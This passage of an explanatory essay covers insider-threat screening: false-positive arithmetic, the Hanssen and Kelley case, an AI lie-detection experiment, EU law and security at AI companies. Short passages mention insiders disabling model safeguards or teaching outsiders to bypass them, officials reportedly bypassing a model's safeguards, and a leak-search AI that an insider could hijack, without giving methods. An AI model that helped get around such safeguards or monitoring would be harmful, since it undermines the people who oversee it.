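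A human investigator can look beyond the records, for example by asking a manager whether the 20 employees had been preparing for an audit. A model could ask the same question if the organization allowed it. The answer might clear most of the employees, but only because it would add evidence that the logs and messages lacked.

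## What can be done with a flagged person

Most sensible responses to a flag amount to a second test. The first result is too weak to act on, so someone gathers more evidence about the flagged people and leaves everyone else alone. For example, an investigator who asks a manager why 21 employees copied the same files is in effect testing each of them again.

### Adding a second test

In serial screening, everyone takes a cheap first test, and only those who fail take a more accurate one. In the National Research Council's example, 8 spies and 1,598 innocent employees fail the first test. Suppose the agency gives all 1,606 a second test that flags 80 percent of spies and 1 percent of innocent people, and the two tests' errors are independent. On average, the second test flags 6.4 spies and 16 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a spy rises from 0.5 percent to 6.4/22.4, or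 about 29 percent.

The first test multiplies the odds of guilt by 5 (0.80/0.16) and the second by 80 (0.80/0.01), so together they multiply the odds by 400. That raises them from 1:999 to 400:999, which is again a probability of 29 percent.

The second test also makes the agency miss more spies. The first test missed two of the ten and the second misses another 1.6 on average, so 3.6 stay at work undetected. Requiring a flag from each of three independent tests with 80 percent sensitivity would catch only 51 percent of spies.

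Two tests are not enough when spies are much rarer. If one employee in 100,000 were a spy, a person flagged by both tests would have a 0.4 percent chance of being one. A third test as good as the second would raise that to about 24 percent, but the agency would then miss half its spies.

All these figures assume that the two tests make errors independently. If the whole staff took the second test, it would wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 innocent employees. If errors are independent, the first test would also have flagged only 16 of those 100. But if the same innocent behavior triggers both tests, the number is higher.

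| Innocent people the second test would flag | Spies left | Innocent people left | Chance that a remaining person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of the 100 also failed the first test (independent errors) | 6.4 | 16 | 29 percent |
| 50 of the 100 also failed the first test | 6.4 | 50 | 11 percent |
| All 100 also failed the first test | 6.4 | 100 | 6 percent |

Two tests are likely to flag the same people when both use the same records. A program that counts copied files and a language model that reads the same logs may both flag a system administrator who copies files at night. Her work schedule or her manager's explanation is better second evidence because it comes from a different source. One advantage of overlap is that the second test loses no spies if both tests catch the same eight. But if 100 innocent people also remain flagged, the chance that a flagged person is guilty is still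 only 7 percent.

The National Research Council found no serious studies of serial screening for security risks, and no federal agency with a standard procedure for combining a polygraph result with other information. It repeatedly asked the Energy Department for its manual on the subject. Officials first said the manual was for official use only, and later that they were still preparing it. So no agency is known to have achieved the 29 percent that a good second test could achieve.

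### When acting on a flag is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that a flagged person is an insider threat, L the loss that acting would prevent if so, and C the cost of acting. Acting prevents an average loss of p·L per flagged person. It is worthwhile when

p·L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Suppose a discreet inquiry costs $20,000 and always identifies a spy. After the first test, about one flagged person in 200 is a spy, so investigating all 1,606 flagged people costs about $32 million, or $4 million per spy found. That may be worth the money if a spy could sell a weapon design. But if only one employee in 100,000 were a spy, the same inquiries would cost about $400 million per spy.

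A second test makes the search much cheaper. If the test costs $1,000 per person, the agency spends $1.6 million on testing and about $450,000 on inquiries into the 22 people who remain, or roughly $320,000 per spy found. Adding the test saves $30 million but misses 1.6 more spies, a saving of about $19 million per additional spy missed. An agency that expects an undetected spy to do more than $19 million in damage should skip the second test and investigate everyone the first test flagged, provided that the inquiries really are harmless to innocent people.

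Dismissal should be compared with an inquiry as well as with doing nothing. If a spy would do $1 billion of damage, a 1 in 200 chance of stopping one is worth $5 million under the formula, which is more than most employees earn in a career. But an inquiry would prevent most of the same loss for $20,000, so dismissal is worthwhile only if the additional loss it prevents exceeds its additional cost. If the agency fears what a spy might do during the inquiry, it can quietly restrict access to the most dangerous files and restore it later. Dismissing everyone flagged would be unfair however large the possible loss, because each of them is 99.5 percent likely to be innocent. Even after two independent tests, 71 percent of those still under suspicion are innocent.

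The harm from a mistake also depends on the job. The National Research Council noted that wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist does more harm to both the physicist and the government than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener, because the physicist will have more trouble finding another employer and the government will have more trouble finding another physicist. Rejecting an applicant usually does less harm than losing a trained employee. The Council advised against basing polygraph policy on a formal cost-benefit calculation, since many of the numbers would be guesses and there is no agreed way to weigh staff morale against a small chance of catching a spy. The dollar figures above are also guesses, useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the base rate and on what the organization does with a flag.

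### The wrong suspect in the Hanssen case

An inquiry does little harm only if it stays discreet and ends when the evidence favors the employee. In the 1990s, the FBI searched for a spy who had betrayed American operations to Moscow. Investigators spent years pursuing a CIA officer, whom CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* identifies as Brian Kelley, but the spy was the FBI's own agent Robert Hanssen. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes the investigation.

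Kelley came under suspicion partly because someone had warned Moscow about an espionage investigation of Felix Bloch, a State Department official. According to Kelley, only about seven people at the CIA knew of that investigation, and the FBI ruled out everyone but him. A list of seven suspects has a high base rate, one in seven, only if the guilty person is on it. The guilty person, Hanssen, worked at the FBI, so he was not on the list.

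Investigators searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and gave him a polygraph, which he passed. Kelley's lawyer says they took this as evidence that he was a perfect spy who could beat the machine. An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer then came to Kelley's door and offered to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and the lawyer says the investigators concluded that he had seen through the trick. They also found his jogging map of a nearby park where Russian agents had been seen, and thought the routes marked on it showed where he left documents.

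Passing the polygraph should have counted in Kelley's favor if failing it would have counted against him. In the Council's example, passing cuts the odds that someone is a spy by about three quarters. But the investigators treated either result as a sign of guilt, so the test could not have cleared him.

In August 1999, investigators confronted Kelley, and the CIA suspended him with pay for about a year and a half. The investigators told his sisters, daughters and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. The FBI finally obtained a recording of the real spy, and someone recognized Hanssen's voice. Kelley was exonerated and went back to the CIA, where he taught other spy catchers about the mistakes in the case.

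The DOJ Office of the Inspector General considered the initial focus on him understandable given what the FBI knew. But the squad became too committed to its theory, partly because it believed that an "objective and scientific process" had identified him. Several senior managers had serious doubts but deferred to the squad, and the FBI's 70-page report to the Justice Department left those doubts out. An analyst who thinks of a computer's score as objective could make the same mistake.

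The false accusation also helped the real spy, Hanssen, whom the FBI did not investigate until late 2000. In 1999 he found the case against the CIA officer in the FBI's computer system. He resumed his espionage partly to warn Moscow about it.

### Costs to the organization

Few flagged employees will go through anything like this, but flagging many people will also harm the organization in smaller ways. As the National Research Council warned about the polygraph, frequent false positives can damage morale and drive away skilled people, some of whom the organization may need for its security.

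False accusations may also discourage reporting. Security offices depend on employees to report foreign contacts and suspicious approaches. Kelley did so promptly, and it was held against him, so a colleague who heard his story would have less reason to come forward. The size of this effect is unknown.

False positives also burden investigators. If each investigator can complete ten inquiries a year, the 1,606 people who fail the first test would occupy about 160 investigators for a year. With about 200 innocent people for each spy, an investigator would encounter one spy every 20 years on average. An investigator who has cleared everyone for a decade may find it hard to take the next case seriously.

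Avoiding false positives can also mean missing real spies. After the arrest of the CIA spy Aldrich Ames in 1994, FBI security managers proposed random polygraphs, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. Robert Hanssen, a spy inside the FBI, never took a polygraph in his 25-year career. He later said that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great.

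That is evidence for deterrence, but not necessarily for polygraphs. Hanssen said that detailed financial disclosure would have deterred him most. He also repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could log such searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation. Some innocent employees may look themselves up out of curiosity, but probably far fewer than would react nervously to a question about espionage.

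### Whether reviewers correct the software

Organizations often promise that a person will review every flag before anyone acts on it. This helps only if the reviewer can tell innocent people from guilty ones and is willing to disagree with the software.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested how people respond to an AI's accusation. They collected true and false written statements about weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart. It was right 67 percent of the time. Then 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct answer, and the writer lost a bonus if accused.

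Some participants judged without the AI, some always saw its verdict, and some could buy the verdict for five pence. The shares below are calculated from the published accusation and accuracy rates.

| Who decided | Liars accused | Truthful writers accused |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 16 percent | 23 percent |
| A person who always saw the AI's verdict | 37 percent | 24 percent |
| A person who could buy the AI's verdict | 33 percent | 31 percent |
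| The AI alone | 81 percent | 47 percent |

People who always saw the AI's verdict accused more than twice as many liars as people judging alone, and barely more of the truthful writers. They were also much more cautious than the AI, since only 40 percent of them made an accusation when it labeled a statement a lie. This is fairly encouraging for human review.

By contrast, 85 percent of people who chose to buy the verdict made an accusation when the AI told them that a statement was a lie. They do not seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with. In a fourth group, people could ask for the verdict but never received it. Those who asked accused 28 percent of writers and those who did not ask accused 21 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who want an AI's opinion may therefore be the most likely to follow it, which is a concern if security offices hire analysts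 who trust their tools.

The experiment was very different from the work of a security office. The participants had only a few sentences to go on and no way to investigate, half of the statements were lies, and a wrong accusation cost a stranger only £2. Professionals with a whole file and several weeks might correct the AI more often, but fear of being blamed for missing a spy might make them do so less often.

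Suppose reviewers look at the 1,606 people who failed the first test and confirm 40 percent of the flags, but are as likely to confirm a flag on an innocent person as on a spy. The review reduces the number of people under suspicion to about 640 innocent people and 3 spies, but the chance that any one of them is a spy is still 0.5 percent, the same as if reviewers had chosen them at random.

The order in which reviewers see the evidence also matters. The National Research Council pointed out that when several polygraph examiners read a chart independently, averaging their opinions cancels out some of their errors. If each examiner sees the earlier verdicts first, they will agree more often but will probably be less accurate. A security office could therefore have reviewers record their own judgment of a file before they see the software's score. It could also slip in suspicious-looking files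 of people it knows to be innocent and count how often reviewers clear them.

### Foreign ties and unequal errors

Some groups of innocent employees are more likely than others to come under suspicion. Judy Philipson, a psychologist who has advised US intelligence agencies, discusses two cases in HSToday's *Four Reasons Why It Will Be Harder to Catch the Next Insider*. In 2014, Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, was falsely accused of illegally accessing data about dams and hiding a meeting with a foreign official. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but she could not return to work. Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, was arrested in 2015 and cleared before trial, but by then he had lost his savings. Philipson concludes from the court documents in Chen's case that Chen's accusers probably focused on negative events and failed to consider more plausible explanations.

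Court records suggest that such cases are part of a pattern. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, examined 276 people charged under the main US law against stealing trade secrets between 1996 and 2020. He counted defendants as possibly innocent if they were acquitted, if prosecutors dropped all charges, or if they were convicted only of something like a false statement to investigators. Of the defendants with Asian names, 26 percent met this definition, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. Among Asian defendants he classified as US citizens, the share was about one in three.

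These figures have limits, most of which Kim acknowledges. Prosecutors sometimes drop a case against a guilty person, for example because a court has excluded key evidence. Kim inferred ethnicity from names and assumed that defendants were citizens unless the documents he checked said otherwise.

A second study, *Red Scare?*, covered 384 individual defendants up to 2021. It used an "outcome test", which assumes that if prosecutors accept weaker evidence against Chinese defendants, more of those cases should fail in court. Defendants with Chinese names were 13.2 percent more likely than others to have their cases dismissed or be acquitted, according to *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary by the Stanford research center SCCEI.

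The difference could have other causes. Cases involving a foreign government or witnesses abroad may be harder to prove even when the evidence looks equally strong at the start. An outcome test can also mislead because it compares average cases, while prejudice would show up mainly in the weakest cases that prosecutors still bring. The abstract of *Red Scare?* reports that the results held when only "arguably 'marginal' cases" were considered, which partly answers the second objection. The two studies also draw on many of the same prosecutions, so their evidence is not fully independent.

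The 26 and 11 percent are shares of the people charged, not of all innocent people, so the gap in false positive rates could be much wider. By Kim's figures, roughly twice as many possibly innocent defendants had Asian names as had Western ones, although Asian Americans were only 4 to 7 percent of the population in those years. But Asian Americans are more common among the scientists and engineers who handle trade secrets, so a fair comparison would need the numbers for those jobs, which the study does not give.

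A false accusation may also harm some groups more than others. Judges denied bail to 7.5 percent of Asian defendants and 1.6 percent of those with Western names, although only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled. The Justice Department issued press releases about 80 percent of defendants with Asian names and 51 percent of those with Western names.

Defenders of this kind of scrutiny can reply that foreign ties are somewhat informative. Using the Cato Institute's count of spies, *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) put the yearly chance of being an identified spy at 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people and 1 in 13.1 million for people born in the United States, a sixfold difference. Herbig found that divided loyalties were a motive for 22 percent of American spies who began after 1989, second only to money at 28 percent.

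The sixfold figure probably overstates the difference for insiders. About two thirds of the offenses against the government in Nowrasteh's data were violations of arms export law. Many of the 172 Mexican-born "spies" had sold weapons to drug cartels and similar groups. Investigators may also have looked harder at immigrants. A screen that focused on immigrants would also miss most American spies. According to a Defense Department study summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, 65 percent of those active since 1990 were born in the United States.

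But suppose the sixfold difference is real, and a program uses it in the statistically best way, by setting a lower threshold for foreign-born employees. On the bell-curve model with an accuracy index of 0.90, a program that flags 16 percent of innocent native-born employees would then flag about 51 percent of innocent foreign-born ones. It would also catch 97 percent of foreign-born spies instead of 80 percent. So a program can use accurate information and still flag innocent immigrants about three times as often as their innocent native-born colleagues. Nearly all the immigrants it flags would be loyal, because spying would be very rare among immigrants even at six times the native-born rate.

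Screening for more specific facts would do less harm. Many loyal employees have a relative in China, but very few have an undisclosed contract with a Chinese military laboratory. Screening for such contracts will flag fewer innocent people, and an employee can answer a question about a contract more easily than a suspicion about her ancestry.

### Rights under European Union law

An American who loses a clearance can appeal, and California regulates automated employment decisions. In the European Union, two laws matter most to a flagged employee of a private company. Both exclude national security activities, so they protect an intelligence officer much less.

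The first is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The employee can generally ask what personal data her employer holds about her and have errors corrected, although national law may allow the employer to withhold some of the data during an investigation. Under Article 22, the employer generally may not rely on automation alone to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but she can then usually give her side, contest the result and demand that a person review it. Dismissal would count as a serious effect, but a discreet inquiry that ends without consequences probably would not.

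An employer cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off on the software's output. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, an employer whose reviewers nearly always follow the software may be violating Article 22.

The second law is the AI Act. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This rules out some proposed successors to the polygraph. The Act also classes as high-risk any AI that monitors employees' behavior or informs decisions to dismiss them, which probably includes most insider-threat software at private companies. Employers must assign competent people to oversee these systems and must tell staff before introducing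 them. They must also tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. An employee seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role.

Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that Parliament approved in June has delayed them. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gives the new date for this group of high-risk systems as December 2, 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also deals with the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias. A developer would need data on ethnic origin to check whether a screen wrongly flags some groups more often than others.

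Until December 2027, an employee flagged by monitoring software will have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which may change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal would amend it, and was before two European Parliament committees in spring 2026.

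## Screening staff at AI companies

Leading AI companies hold secrets that foreign governments want. But they are private employers, and the government's clearance system does not cover most of their work, so they have to decide for themselves whom to screen and how.

### What an insider could take or damage

An insider could steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the company's permission and train away its safeguards. Weights are large files, so a company can keep them on a few servers and guard those closely.

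Research methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, examines how companies could protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, improvements in these techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods would need an eighth of the computing power for the same result. The methods are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can explain some of them in a 30-minute call.

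An insider could also damage the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The employee might switch them off, tamper with the training data, or tell outsiders how to get around them. Such knowledge matters to governments too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after officials reportedly found ways to bypass their safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Sabotaging safeguards doesn't require copying files, so a system that looks for large downloads would miss it.

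### Known thefts and how they came to light

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The stolen material described the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains large AI models. According to the indictment, Ding began copying text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop in May 2022, then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also involved with two Chinese technology companies during this period, one of which he had founded.

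Google did not catch Linwei Ding uploading files until December 2023. The flag was correct, but the first human review accepted his innocent explanation even though he was guilty. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found his earlier uploads only after it learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

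An older case involved a competitor instead of a foreign country. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

There appears to be no public case of an employee convicted of stealing a leading model's weights. But weights have leaked through people outside the company. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an older Mistral model, according to Mistral's chief executive. He joked about the leak instead of suing. Even a perfect screen of Mistral's own staff would not have prevented it.

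These cases are too few to give a base rate. Many thefts never become public, and Google nearly missed most of Ding's. Two convictions in more than a decade, at a company with more than 100,000 employees, may therefore make such thieves look rarer than they are.

### What the companies say about insider risk

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 Financial Times report on how large technology companies were responding to state espionage. OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI said that it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously, but gave few details about its methods.

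Some measures are physical. OpenAI's offices have turnstiles, "tented spaces", and different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. At Meta, the team working on the most advanced AI has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Before listing its shares, Anthropic also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a filing that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and would probably continue to do so. It warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

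A company can screen for applicants with false identities much more reliably than for employees who are pressured into spying. Documents, former employers and a meeting in person can confirm or disprove an applicant's identity. False identities are also likely to be more common among applicants than spies are among employees, since a fraudster can apply to hundreds of companies. Pressure on an employee may begin years after she is hired, too late for a check during hiring to detect.

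Anthropic has acknowledged in its safety policy that insiders are hard to stop. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protections for its most capable model. The standard for these protections did not require them to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people with lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights. But the protections did require two people to authorize access to the weights, and they limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them.

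None of these statements gives a false positive rate or says how many employees the company investigated and cleared. "Insider-risk monitoring" could mean a log of file transfers or a language model that reads everyone's messages, and these would affect innocent staff very differently.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 standard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five cumulative security levels for research methods, each designed to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs and consists mostly of ordinary computer security. The table shows the main measures concerning employees at the other four levels.

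| Level | Attackers it should stop | Checks on people | Limits on what they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Security training, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Screening of new hires, behavior monitoring, random spot checks | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorized people |
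| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their usual operations | Surveillance for insider risk, reporting of relationships, mandatory vacations | Two people needed for the most sensitive material, separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Government clearance or an equivalent, travel restrictions, no remote work | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

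Level 4 goes much further than the behavior monitoring at level 3. It combines data on building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and message content, and a security team reviews anyone who deviates from the normal pattern. Mandatory vacations are a cheaper way to find misconduct, because the person who fills in may notice what the absent employee has been hiding.

RAND's study describes what a company would probably need to protect a given method from a given attacker. It does not recommend a level, and leaves the company to decide whether the protection is worthwhile. Levels 4 and 5 would change daily life considerably, and Level 5 includes living quarters on site.

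The levels are based on expert judgment. Twenty people took part in a workshop in May 2025, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts. Three participants specialized in attacks through human sources and one in AI research. Participants rated how feasible each attack would be and how well each defense would work. These ratings are a reasonable way to list threats, but nobody measured how many insiders the proposed screening would catch or how many innocent people it would flag. According to the study, planted spies are still difficult to detect at level 4, and requiring clearances at level 5 is a more direct but imperfect defense.

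The experts broadly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations were among the main risks, but they disagreed about the most restrictive measures. Neither side generally disputed that strong security was needed or that it would be expensive. They differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth so much disruption.

A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is writing a standard for the highest level. About 50 people from AI companies, government and other organizations are taking part, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants US companies to be able to reach that level within three to six months of deciding to, and says current best practice falls short.

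The resulting SL5 standard sorts work within a company into five sensitivity levels, which are separate from the five security levels. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on foreign employees and export controls, describes the standard's approach as graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. A cafeteria worker would therefore not go through the same checks as an engineer who maintains the servers that hold the model weights. This affects the number of false positives because it determines how many people the company screens.

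### Screening 3,000 people or only 100

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees, three of whom are insider threats. Its screen flags 80 percent of insider threats and 1 percent of innocent people. The company can screen everyone, or only the 100 employees who can copy the model weights, one of whom is an insider threat.

| | Everyone | Only those who can copy weights |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 3,000 | 100 |
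| Insiders among them | 3 | 1 |
| Insiders flagged, on average | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Innocent people flagged, on average | 30 | 1 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an insider | 7 percent | 45 percent |

Screening the smaller group flags about one-thirtieth as many innocent people and still has an 80 percent chance of catching the insider who could do the most damage. The other two insiders, who go unscreened, cannot copy the weights but may know valuable research methods.

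The number of innocent people flagged falls from 30 to 1 only because the group is smaller. The chance that a flagged person is an insider rises from 7 to 45 percent on the assumption that insiders are ten times as common among the 100 as among the whole staff. If they were equally common in both groups, the 100 would contain 0.1 insiders on average, and the chance would still be 7 percent. If they were twice as common among the 100, as known spies are among Top Secret holders compared with all cleared people, the chance would be about 14 percent.

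Nobody has measured the difference at an AI company, but it could be tenfold, since a foreign intelligence service that wants the model weights has a strong reason to recruit someone with access to them.

Three insiders among 3,000 employees is also far too high a rate for spies. If one employee in 100,000 were a spy, screening the whole staff would flag about 1,250 innocent people for each spy caught. These figures assume that screening flags 1 percent of innocent people over the whole period, not 1 percent of user-days.

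A small group is also easier to know well. Managers can interview all 100 people regularly and learn, for example, why one of them works at night. With 3,000 employees, the company would have to rely on software to choose whom to interview.

### The government's offer to help with vetting

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on June 5, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, joint tests of AI systems, protection for data centers and "assisting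 with personnel vetting".

The word "may" makes vetting optional, so the agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. The memorandum also does not define the assistance. If an agency only checks employees' names against its files on known foreign agents, it will flag few innocent people, apart from those who share a name with someone in the files. It will also miss any spy the government does not already know about. If the agency instead investigates each employee as it would an applicant for a clearance, it will find many more facts that are only weakly connected with espionage, such as debts and foreign relatives.

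On October 4, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. The government may intend to organize the partnerships through this task force, but the announcement does not seem to have promised any vetting. No AI company appears to have said publicly that the government has helped vet its staff, though such help could be secret.

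### Foreign-born staff

The most contentious question is whether companies should deny foreign nationals access to their most advanced models. According to Just Security, Trump administration officials had suggested denying foreign employees of US AI companies this access, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order.

On June 12, a week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department came close to imposing such a rule on Anthropic. It required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could access two of the company's models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the requirement on June 30. The order did not involve vetting, so it applied to people regardless of their loyalty.

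The argument for restrictions is serious. A foreign government can threaten an employee's parents at home, and an employee who has done nothing wrong and means no harm may give in. Screening for past misconduct cannot detect that risk. Stolen weights also cannot be recovered, so a government may prefer a crude preventive rule to investigating thefts afterward, even successfully. At RAND's level 5, only people cleared by a single country can access the most sensitive methods, which are not routinely shared with foreign nationals.

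American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a count in which 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. China is recruiting such researchers, so broadly excluding them could send their knowledge to the country the United States wants to keep it from.

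Birthplace is also a poor way to identify insiders when most employees were born abroad. Suppose that 70 percent of the 3,000 employees were foreign-born and, to take a high estimate, six times as likely as the others to be insider threats. On average, the foreign-born group would include 2.8 of the three insiders and about 2,097 innocent people, so barring them all would exclude about 750 innocent people for each insider. A foreign-born employee would have a 1 in 750 chance of being an insider, not much higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance for the whole staff.

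Just Security proposes that companies vet employees according to how much harm their access would let them do. The proposal is modeled on technology control plans, the written procedures that defense contractors and chip makers already use to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines.

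This would burden far fewer people than a ban. But the middle level could still flag many innocent employees, depending on what counts as a foreign contact. The arms-export rules that Just Security offers as a model include regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals among their criteria. An engineer who calls her mother in Shanghai every week and visits her every year meets both. Given the earlier evidence on unequal errors, companies have reason to test each criterion on employees they have already cleared and count how many it would have flagged.

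Vetting also cannot remove legal limits on what some employees may see. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country, so a company may need a license to share that technology with a Chinese researcher whom it trusts completely. US policy is to refuse licenses to Chinese nationals for technical data about weapons. Just Security suggests keeping such employees away from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, but not from advanced models in general.

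### California's law on background reports

Most leading US AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background checks. An employer that obtains an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers and get her written permission. She can also ask for a copy of the report.

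Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A real spy could learn from the assessment what investigators know and how they found out.

But the report is also an innocent applicant's best chance of correcting a mistake. Suppose an investigator confuses her with another researcher with the same name at a Chinese military university. She could disprove this in minutes if she saw the report. If the company turns her down without showing it to her, neither of them will learn of the error, and the company will record the case as a successful screening.

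Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could override the California rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs. Either would protect investigators' sources, but the applicant would have less opportunity to respond than someone denied a government clearance, who normally receives the reasons and can appeal. As a compromise, an independent reviewer could see the full file and ask the applicant factual questions, such as where she worked in 2019, without revealing why they matter.

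### Tracing a leak that has already happened

OpenAI has reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT to search for leakers. This search starts with a higher base rate than any of these screens because a leak has certainly occurred and few people may have had access to the information.

Suppose 12 people could open a document and one of them leaked it. A test with the same error rates as before would have an 80 percent chance of flagging the leaker and would flag 0.11 innocent people on average, so a flagged person would have an 88 percent chance of being the leaker. If the information had instead appeared in a channel with 600 members, the test would flag about six innocent people on average, and the chance that a flagged person was the leaker would fall to 12 percent.

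These figures apply to a further test of the people on the list. Being on the list is not an accusation. If the model returns 12 names, at least 11 of those people will usually be innocent, and all 12 may be if the leaker heard the information in conversation and is not on the list. The FBI made this kind of mistake when it suspected Brian Kelley.

To narrow the list further, the company can use a method from RAND's level 4 and give different people slightly different versions of a document. If each of the 12 had a unique version, the leaked text would point to one person's copy. That is much stronger evidence than access alone, although someone else could have taken that copy.

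A search tool with access to everything is also a security risk. The Decoder suggests that the special ChatGPT may be based on an internal OpenAI agent that answers employees' questions using Slack messages, Google Docs and other company records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such internal tools can show people information they have no right to see. An insider who gained control of the leak search could read confidential messages across the company and check whether anyone suspected him, as Robert Hanssen did with the FBI's case system.

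### Leakers and whistleblowers

When a whistleblower discloses information to expose wrongdoing or danger, the company's security office can see the disclosure as a leak. An employee who copies internal safety reports and contacts an outsider leaves similar records whether the outsider is a competitor, a journalist or a regulator.

A 2016 federal statute gives employees immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Whether a disclosure is legal can therefore depend on who receives it and why, and a program that counts copied files does not record either.

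Suppose that in one year 30 of a company's 3,000 employees send internal safety material to outside evaluators, lawyers or regulators for legitimate reasons, and one employee sends secrets to a competitor. A screen that flags anyone who sends sensitive files outside the company would flag the thief and 30 people who were doing their jobs or reporting a concern, so 30 of these 31 flags would be false positives. If employees learned that contacting a regulator would put them under investigation, some would stop, and the company and the public would not hear their warnings.

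Employers and staff can disagree sharply about whether a disclosure was legitimate, as they did at OpenAI in October 2026. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

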